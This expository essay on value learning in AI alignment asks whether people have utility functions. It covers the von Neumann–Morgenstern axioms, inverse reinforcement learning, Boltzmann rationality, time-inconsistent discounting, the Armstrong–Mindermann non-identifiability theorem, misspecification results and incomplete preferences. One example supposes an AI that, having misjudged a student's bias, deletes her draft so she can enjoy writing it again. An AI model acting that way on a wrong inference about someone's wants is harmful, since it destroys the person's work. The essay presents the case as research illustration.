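# Do people have a utility function? Rational, time-inconsistent, changing and deferential models of humans in AI alignment

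## What it means to model a person as a utility maximiser

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that an observer can describe a person's choices as seeking the highest expected number. An option's expected number is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to predict what people buy and save, and philosophers use them to state what rational choice requires. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, use them to state what a machine should learn about the people it serves. They usually model a person as maximising one fixed utility function, with some random error. Nobody can observe this function directly, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

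### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A utility function has to represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10 for her, staying dry with one 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and taking it 4, so she should leave it at home.

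In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive the distances between a person's utilities from her choices between lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. We can now use these numbers to predict choices she hasn't yet been offered. A coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2, so she should turn it down for Bangkok. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. We could equally set Amsterdam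 at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4, so her numbers can't be compared with another person's.

The procedure works only for someone whose preferences satisfy the four axioms. Completeness requires that she prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. Continuity requires that some mixture of the best and worst of three options be exactly as good to her as the middle one, which is why the search above could stop at 3/4. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leave their order unchanged. For example, if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, she also likes a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home at least as much as one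 between Bangkok and staying at home.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does, and that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The axioms don't limit what she can want, so someone who gives all her money away can satisfy them as well as a miser can. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to recover a person's own degrees of belief along with her utilities by adding further axioms. Neither theorem shows that real people satisfy the axioms, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person has to.

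### How alignment research took the model over

Most of what people want takes many steps to get, so computer scientists needed a version of the model for sequences of choices. They use the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The reward function is the step-by-step counterpart of a utility function, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same dish two nights running. To express that taste, the reward must depend on last night's dish as well as tonight's, so the modeller has to include last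 night's dish in the state.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and the machine learns how to behave. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function the person is pursuing. Suppose a commuter takes the longer road along the river every morning. The algorithm looks for reward functions under which the river road is the best choice, and it will find several, since a liking for the view and a dislike of traffic lights both fit. Behaviour alone provably does not determine the reward function.

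Why go to this trouble, when a machine could simply copy the commuter? Because a copy inherits her mistakes. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the more demanding aim of learning an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, so that an AI system maximising it could do better for them than they do for themselves. That aim requires some account of where people go wrong. The most common account in alignment is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better options are chosen exponentially more often. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give it as

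P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she never errs. Take the traveller again, with Cardiff at 1, Bangkok at 3/4 and Amsterdam at 0, and let β be 10. She then picks Cardiff over Bangkok about 92% of the time, and Cardiff over Amsterdam more than 99.99% of the time. So errors cluster where little is at stake, which is plausible enough for slips of attention. It is much less plausible for someone who eats too much every evening and regrets it every morning. Her lapses are regular and large, and the formula leaves room for only two readings of them: either she wants the food, or her β is low.

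In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues built the inference into a game. In an assistance game (which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with a range of hypotheses about it, revises them as it watches the person act, and accounts for its remaining uncertainty when choosing its own actions. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an essay on an alignment forum, repeats the standard example of a machine that watches someone get her morning coffee. The machine should learn to help her make it, not to want coffee itself.

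The same model reached consumer products through the training of language models. Annotators see two responses to a request and mark the better one. Engineers then assume that the probability of marking response A over response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

which is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with r as the reward. They fit a neural network for r to the recorded choices and adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, direct preference optimisation, a later method that dispenses with the separate reward network, keeps the assumption that a reward function describes human preferences well. There is some distance by now from the holidaymaker and her lotteries. The outcomes are passages of text, and the choices usually come from a pool of annotators, so the fitted function need not be the utility function of any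 one of them.

### Three claims that people run together

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the outlook behind these methods preferentism, roughly the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI should satisfy those preferences. They describe it as a cluster of theses rather than a single theory. Three of these claims need to be considered separately, because evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against another.

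One is the predictive claim that people behave as if they maximised utility. Without restrictions, this claim rules out no behaviour, because any sequence of actions maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to all others. It becomes testable with sensible limits on what may count as an outcome and on how much the function may vary from one occasion to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility reports that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life choice situations.

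Another claim is that people have a hidden utility function that explains their choices and that a good enough observer could find. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not show this. A physicist can describe a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl as minimising its height, but the marble has no aim. The philosophers Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg have all argued that a person whom a utility function can represent need not have one. One theorist can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, with orderly degrees of belief, while another represents the same agent as failing to maximise it, with disorderly ones. Much depends on what a preference is. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition take it to be a choice or a disposition to choose, in which case there is nothing further to find. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according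 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, take it to be a judgment that explains choice. On their view, a person can also have definite wants and act on them badly, like a chess player who wants to win but blunders.

The third claim is that an AI should act on a utility function when it acts for a person. This is a claim about design, and it could be true even if the other two are false. One commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that no system could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway, so replacing them with a consistent approximation loses little. In the discussion under his own essay, Shah suggests ranking every possible sequence of actions, taking the best, and finding a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function does exist if the ranking does. But as another participant objected, the ranking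 consists of the same hard judgments about what is best that nobody knows how to make precise, so the argument shows that a function exists without helping anyone find it. Someone could also accept that people have utility functions and still reject the design claim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate among themselves.

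### Discounting and plans that hold

A person who plans ahead has to weigh next year against today. The standard formula comes from a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, set it out, the value at time t of a stream of consumption c is

U_t = Σ D(k) · u(c_{t+k}), with D(k) = (1 / (1 + ρ))^k

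Here u is the utility of consumption in a single period, D(k) is the weight on a period k periods away, and ρ is the discount rate. This is exponential discounting, in which each additional period of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. At a discount rate of 5% a year, utility next year gets about 95% of the weight of utility this year, and utility ten years from now gets about 61%.

An exponential discounter's plans stay stable because the weight she gives a reward shrinks by the same proportion with each day of delay. Many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, they take $100 at once over $110 the next day. An exponential discounter cannot switch in this way. If we treat dollars as utility and let γ be the daily factor by which her weights shrink, she prefers the later sum in advance when 110γ³¹ is greater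 than 100γ³⁰, which means γ is above roughly 0.91. The same condition determines her choice on the thirtieth day. A hyperbolic discounter who gives a reward k days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2k) does switch. Thirty days ahead, the $110 is worth 15.3 to her and the $100 is worth 14.3, so she plans to wait. On the thirtieth day they are worth 91.7 and 100, so she takes the $100.

Robert Strotz proved in the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind that keeps plans consistent over time, provided the weight on a reward depends only on how long it is delayed. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights change with the agent's age as well, and found that plans stay consistent exactly when, at every age, the weights on the remaining dates are in the same proportions as they were at the start. For example, someone who counts every year up to a fixed date in full, and nothing after it, makes consistent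 plans without discounting exponentially. Someone who always looks exactly two steps ahead may not. In one of their examples, such an agent can stop and collect a reward at any step, and the reward rises with waiting, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At each step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything.

None of this is evidence that people discount exponentially. Samuelson, who invented the formula, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that individuals maximise such a sum, and he disavowed any connection between utility as he defined it and welfare. Frederick and colleagues attribute the formula's later dominance largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest.

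### Three departures from the model

A woman sets her alarm on Sunday night so that she can run before work. At six on Monday she switches it off and goes back to sleep, at noon she wishes she had run, and that night she sets the alarm again. Her preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that she ranks the same options for a given date differently as that date approaches, even though she has learned nothing new.

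Preference change is a lasting change in what a person wants. For example, a lawyer might want a partnership more than anything at twenty-five, then turn one down at forty to teach in a school, and not waver afterwards. At twenty-five, she would have thought a life of teaching was a waste.

The third case is a man who has to decide whether doctors should withdraw treatment from his dying father. He has no settled view, so he asks his priest and comes to share the priest's view. He would have come to the opposite view if the priest had held it. This is moral deference, which means holding a moral view because another person or group holds it. Not all of his values have to be deferential. He may trust his priest, or believe that needless suffering is bad, without deferring to anyone, and that part of his values is his anchor.

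Samuelson's formula helps distinguish the cases. Economists usually attribute the runner's trouble to D, the weights on different dates, because she may value fitness and sleep exactly as she did last year. The lawyer's u has changed, and no choice of weights will restore it. The son's u depends on other people's judgments, so an observer who studied only him would miss part of what determines it, no matter how long they studied him. The departures can also combine. If the priest changes his mind, deference will produce a lasting change in what the son wants.

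New information can change a person's behaviour without changing her utility function. If the forecast for the walker with the umbrella improves from a 60% chance of rain to 40%, the value of leaving the umbrella behind rises from 4 to 6, and she leaves it. Lack of information doesn't explain the behaviour of the runner or Ulysses. The runner knew on Sunday exactly how the bed would feel on Monday, and in Homer's story Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he foresees that the sirens' song will make him abandon his voyage. The lawyer's case depends on whether a full and accurate account of teaching would have won her over at twenty-five. If it would have, she only lacked information about something she already valued.

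The son is harder to classify. When he asks a doctor whether his father can feel pain, he is gathering facts. If there are also moral facts, and the priest knows them better than he does, then asking the priest is another way of gathering information, and the son's underlying values may be as fixed as the walker's. If there are no moral facts, the priest's answer gives him a value he did not have before. These two descriptions of the son can predict the same behaviour, but they have different implications for what a machine should do if the priest turns out to be unreliable.

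The usual alignment methods leave all this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that aligning a system with a person's "rewards" assumes, among other things, that her preferences are static and asocial. A reader suggested to Shah that different life experiences would have given the same person different values. Shah replied that, if values work that way, any framework in which an AI optimises expected utility on the person's behalf is in difficulty, including his own. He suggested avoiding the problem by starting from the person as she is now, including her memories. That settles which past experiences count, but her values may still change in different ways depending on which arguments she happens to hear next.

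Several kinds of evidence bear on how serious these departures are. Mathematical proofs can establish what any observer could or could not infer from behaviour under stated assumptions, but not whether people meet those assumptions. Whether a person ought to have consistent preferences, and whether a machine ought to impose them on her behalf, are philosophical questions that no experiment will settle. Laboratory experiments can show whether people reverse their choices when only the date has changed. They are too short to detect a change like the lawyer's, which requires surveys that ask the same people the same questions over many years. Studies that vary what other people, or AI systems, tell participants can measure how much their tastes and moral views change in response. Formal models can work out what a machine should do if a given departure is real, and how much worse it would do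 by ignoring it.

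## Proofs about whether behaviour can reveal a hidden utility function

Suppose a woman drinks tea on 90% of mornings and coffee on the rest, and an observer wants to know how much more she values tea. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the formula for two options gives 0.9 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee. So d is ln 9, or about 2.2. But β could also be −1. Someone with a negative β picks the worse option more often than the better one, so d would then be about −2.2. Or she may choose tea 90% of the time out of habit, regardless of which drink she would enjoy more, in which case d could be anything, including zero. All three accounts predict her choices equally well.

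Watching her in new situations doesn't show which account is right. Suppose we start paying her 50p whenever she takes coffee, and tea falls to 80% of mornings. With β = 1, d has dropped from ln 9 to ln 4, so 50p is worth about 0.8 to her. With β = −1, 50p is worth about −0.8, so she dislikes money but tends to choose the option she likes less. The habit account only needs a second habit for mornings when she is offered money. Most of us would reject the last two accounts at once, but we would be relying on a belief that people like money, which we didn't get from watching her choose between tea and coffee.

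### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They start with a Markov decision process that has no reward function. A person's behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives her action in every state. Her planner p is the process, including her mistakes and biases, that turns her reward function R into that policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, so it could learn nothing more by watching her.

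For every policy and every reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. One such planner returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function. A machine that has to act without knowing the reward function also can't avoid the risk of large losses by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which implies that whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose under any reward function.

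The commuter who might like the river view or dislike traffic lights is an easier case. If we know that she plans well, we can find out which by watching her choose between roads that have both a view and lights, only one of them, or neither. If we don't know how she plans, watching those choices doesn't help, because π already includes all of them.

Preferring simple theories, as scientists do because many theories always fit their data, does not rule out every absurd pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object, and found three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann's policies are deterministic, so to apply them to the tea drinker, her choice must depend on the date and on what she drank before. Say she has tea on the sixth of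 the month and coffee on the seventh.

One pair makes her perfectly rational. Its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, she wanted tea on the sixth and coffee on the seventh, and got both. Another pair makes her perfectly anti-rational. Its planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever she does, so every morning she gets the drink she least wants. The last pair makes her indifferent to all outcomes. Its reward function is zero everywhere, and its planner produces her behaviour regardless of reward.

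The three absurd pairs are simple because short programs can build them from the simplest compatible pair. One program runs that pair's planner on its reward function to recover π, and another turns π into any of the absurd pairs. For the rational pair, for example, the second program looks up what π does in a given state and returns 1 for that action. Neither program gets longer if the person is more complicated. So the description of each absurd pair is longer than that of the simplest pair by at most a small constant, which hardly matters when a description of a person might run to billions of bits.

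If we take the planner and reward function we want, and put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner, we get a second pair of nearly the same length. The two signs cancel, so the second pair still predicts every action correctly, but its reward function is the reverse of what the person wants. A machine that maximised that reward function would always work against her.

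How simple a pair is depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the intended pair is the shortest. Their result covers languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as negation and picking the largest number in a list. They also conjecture that the intended pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The main result does not depend on this conjecture, because simplicity could not pick out the intended pair even if it were the same length as the absurd ones.

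Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains if we also count running time, provided that planners can read the code of a reward function. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the indifferent pair, and penalising only complicated planners favours the other two. Rohin Shah notes, in a comment added to a blog post where Armstrong restates the result, that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the penalties machine learning engineers use in practice, though he finds it suggestive.

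### Whether people might still have values

In that post, Armstrong writes that "Humans have no values" unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. As a claim about what people are like, this goes beyond the theorem, which holds for every policy, including those of agents that certainly have a reward function. For example, if a chess program's author wrote its reward function into the source code, its moves would still be compatible with the same three absurd pairs, and nobody could recover the reward function from the moves without further assumptions. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against people having a reward function. A commenter on the post argues that if a person was never composed of a planner and a reward function, then no way of dividing her up is true, and some are merely more useful than others.

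Even if we could read a person's source code, we would need assumptions about what its parts represent to work out what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls. She may want to win, and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him, and be judging her chances by his confident manner, which suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call is consistent with both explanations. If we could see her algorithm, we could check whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above a half or below it, and whether the estimate comes from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

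Armstrong gives another example that bears on preference change. An agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and from then on it presses a different button. The outsider may have coerced an agent that still wants to press the first button, freed one that always wanted to press the second, or changed what the agent wants. All three descriptions fit the agent's behaviour, even though we know its whole algorithm. Similarly, the behaviour of the lawyer who gave up a partnership to teach doesn't settle whether her values changed between twenty-five and forty or whether she was acting against them at one of those ages.

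### Adding assumptions

People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which behaviour expresses a person's values and which is error. Shah collects several candidates in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, such as that regret is a sign of a mistake, or that what people say about their values should mostly match what they do. One commenter doubted that people can tell someone who pursues a goal from someone who tries to avoid it and fails. If he heard that one business owner was maximising profit and another was failing to minimise it, he would suspect that there was no difference between them. Shah replied that he would disbelieve the story about the second owner, since he has a strong prior that people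 pursue what they want. Another commenter suggested that we understand each other by simulating one another on similar hardware, which would mean that the assumption is built into our brains.

A few obvious assumptions about what people want can rule out some reward functions, but they may not be enough to identify the right one. A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this one example ruled out both the anti-rational account, which implies that he wanted to stab himself, and the indifferent account, which implies that he didn't care. It does so only for someone who already knows that people would rather eat than be hurt. Armstrong accepted that such examples rule out particular reward functions, but argued that a great many wrong ones would remain, and that ruling them all out would amount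 to writing the right one by hand. The commenter replied that a reasonably large set of examples might generalise, and they did not settle the matter.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make weaker assumptions by training a neural network to imitate the planner. They worried about observers who assume the wrong bias. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long things take will understand why she missed it. An observer who assumes that she overvalues the present may conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and a machine with that belief might delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

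Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around small grids where seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. Some agents planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how often they would slip. Every type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The network had to infer the rewards from the agents' behaviour. The researchers then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward that plan collected.

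| Planner | True reward collected, average over all agents | True reward collected, perfect agent | Perfect agent's actions predicted on new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learned, with true rewards given for most grids | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 72% |

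The bottom row is an experimental example of the theorem. With no starting point, the network predicted the agent's actions best but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Better predictions are therefore not evidence that a system has understood someone's values. The two successful methods each relied on a normative assumption, either that the agent's rewards were known for some tasks or that the agent was close to rational. Both also assumed that an agent plans in the same way on every grid, but people may well have different biases at work and at home.

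The drawback of learning the planner was that the network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact formula that assumed near-perfect planning, they obtained 96% of the reward when learning from naive hyperbolic discounters, against 91% for the better of the two learned planners, even though the formula ignored the agents' bias and the learned planners had adapted to it. The same formula obtained only 9% when learning from the agent whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. The researchers concluded that machines will need some knowledge of human biases as well as data, at least until networks plan better. They had no human participants, so the figures don't show how well either approach would work on people.

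### Penalising contrived utility functions

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who defends the rational model of people more generally, thinks that behaviour can identify a utility function after all. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes a measure of how agent-like a policy is. She pairs each candidate utility function with a set of prior beliefs and scores the pair by how well the policy maximises the function, minus the length of the shortest description of the function and the beliefs. The highest score is the policy's degree of agency, and the candidate that achieves it is the natural guess at what the agent wants. She interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

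Suppose a policy takes a million bits to describe. The utility function that rewards exactly this policy also takes about a million bits, so the penalty cancels the credit and the score is close to zero. If the policy is the skilled pursuit of a goal that takes ten thousand bits to describe, the goal can score up to 990,000. The perfectly rational pair therefore scores close to zero, because its reward function is a copy of the person's behaviour.

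The penalty barely affects the indifferent pair, because a function that is zero everywhere is as short as a function can be. But every policy, including doing nothing, does equally well by that function, so none of the million bits helps to maximise it and it scores about zero. The penalty also cannot remove the twin with the reversed reward function, which is only a minus sign longer than the original. The twin scores badly because Kosoy gives credit for maximising a function and never for minimising it. Her measure can therefore exclude the simple absurd pairs as well as the contrived one, at least for a capable agent. It does so by assuming that people pursue what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although few people would object to it.

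A penalty on length protects us from elaborate misreadings of a person, but simple mistakes are harder to exclude. For the person who overeats every evening and regrets it, adding a taste for late meals to her utility function may take only a few bits, and the addition earns credit every evening. The measure would then tend to count her lapses as something she wants.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also leaves the mathematical question open. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two different utility functions, those functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. She later marked this version of the conjecture as false, but hoped that other versions might hold. She also notes that inferring a utility function from behaviour could be nearly perfect only in the limit of unlimited agency, where the agent already acts optimally and needs no help. For any other agent, errors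 in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

All of these proposals rest on some model of how people's behaviour relates to their values, and no such model will be exactly right. Small errors can matter a lot when rewards are delayed. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward ten steps away. If she multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.8 for each step of delay, the later reward must be worth 9.3 to her. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer that it is worth 2.9. If the observer must choose for her between that reward and one worth 5 at the same step, the observer will wrongly choose the one worth 5.

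Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging one applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model of a person, any set of observed actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every state. Yet the squared error in the reward parameters inferred for her is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing her probabilities only at the exact actions that the observer happened to record, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

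For the encouraging theorem, they assume that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, averaged over the states she visits. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The condition roughly means that raising the reward of chocolate never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

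A linear limit can still be very high. For a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, they prove that D is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (assumed discount factor − true discount factor), divided by (1 − true factor) × (1 − assumed factor). With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.95 and an assumed factor of 0.99, the limit is 640. If the model gives every action at least a 1% chance, D can't exceed 4.6 anyway, so the theorem's limit is uninformative in this case.

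Their experiments gave better results. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident agents on grids, and collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate them, then moved the assumed model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved. This was an easy test in some respects. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, and every model along the way was a mixture of the near-perfect pilot and the true model. A psychologist who improves a model of a person may correct one part of it and leave another badly wrong. Hong and colleagues also assume that one reward function fits the data best,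 which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring errors by the squared distance between reward functions. A tiny reward function and its negative are very close by that measure, though a machine that maximised one would do the worst possible thing by the other. They instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The standard method infers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the observer has the right β, discount factor and model of the environment. Skalse and Abate derive the exact conditions under which a wrong model keeps the error below a given threshold, and they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large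 errors in the reward. The three models that researchers use most all assume exponential discounting, so none of them fits someone who discounts hyperbolically.

These results are compatible with the Lunar Lander experiment. Skalse and Abate call a model robust only if it keeps the error small for every reward function the person might have, whereas Hong and colleagues studied a few biases in a few environments. A machine could infer most people's reward functions fairly well, get a few disastrously wrong, and might be unable to tell which. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their limit when its condition fails could make catastrophic inferences without noticing.

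An observer who knows how a person is irrational can sometimes learn more about her preferences from her behaviour than he could if she were rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan describe such a case in *Human irrationality* (2021). Two rewards lie in opposite directions, and there is a hole nearby. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell from her move which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

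## Arguments over whether people should be treated as having one utility function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to one where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. Suppose she knows the facts about both countries and still can't say which life she prefers. An observer could still assign each life a utility. Behaviour alone can't show that these utilities are wrong, so we need other reasons to accept or reject them.

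### How people form preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and they propose a model with three stages. The emigrant first judges each country by each of her values, such as freedom and security. She then tries to weigh these judgments against one another, which may or may not produce a ranking of the two lives. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking she has. A utility function can represent the ranking but not the reasons for it, and an observer would need those reasons to predict what she would think of a third country she hasn't yet been offered. This is an argument against the hidden-function claim, that a good enough observer could find a utility function that explains her choices.

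A defender of utility functions could treat freedom and security as inputs to the function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that many values are too complicated to treat as simple features. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. That makes the inputs hard to compute, but it doesn't rule out a utility function, which can take the result of any calculation as an input. Their more serious reply is that a utility function requires that a person can always trade one value off against another, and perhaps people can't.

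Even when people do make trade-offs, they may not know in advance which ones they would accept. One commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, an essay on an alignment forum, gives the example of designing a vase that should be light, cheap, strong and large. Optimisation software usually needs a formula that combines these into one number, so the designer has to guess how much strength is worth an extra gram. She learns which trade-offs she would accept only by comparing several finished vases, each the best under a different formula. If people's preferences about their lives work the same way, an AI that asks them for a formula at the start will get only a guess.

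*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) objects that utility theory treats a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and returns a choice. Sotala's example is American law, which once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, because otherwise every transcontinental flight would have exposed its operator to countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. A machine that had learned only that people wanted ownership to extend upwards indefinitely could not have reached this conclusion, because it would have had no information about why they wanted it.

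Sotala also points to conflicts within a person. In a test called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and the other with two, and receives the tray she did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. They clearly don't prefer two treats to five, so the case counts against inferring preferences directly from choices. It doesn't rule out hidden utility functions, because a defender can say that the child wants more treats and is bad at getting them. A drug addict who wants the drug, and also wants not to want it, is harder for the defender to explain, because his desires conflict and neither is a mistake.

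Another complication is that wanting something and liking it involve distinct processes in the brain, and experimenters can suppress one without the other. Sotala thinks that things we both want and like should count for more than things we only want, a distinction that choices don't reveal. His preliminary definition is that values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that feelings attached to those concepts record how good the situations are. This keeps something close to a hidden function, since he borrows the idea of a value function from reinforcement learning, where it gives each state a number for the reward expected to follow. But he rejects defining values by a fixed ranking of outcomes with nothing underlying it.

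### Values that don't share a scale

Suppose the emigrant scores life at home 8 for freedom and 2 for security, and life abroad 2 for freedom and 8 for security. If w is the weight she gives to freedom and 1 − w the weight she gives to security, then

home = 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

abroad = 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w

Home scores higher at w = 0.6, by 5.6 to 4.4, and lower by the same margin at w = 0.4. If she thinks any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, and has no reason to settle on one, neither life is better for her.

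This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two options should take either one once it becomes slightly better. Suppose the emigrant is offered £1,000 to stay, which raises her security at home to 2.5. Home with the money scores higher than home without it at every weight in her range. But at w = 0.4 it scores 4.7, below the 5.6 for going abroad, so she still can't rank the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. Preferences with gaps are usually called incomplete, because they violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom.

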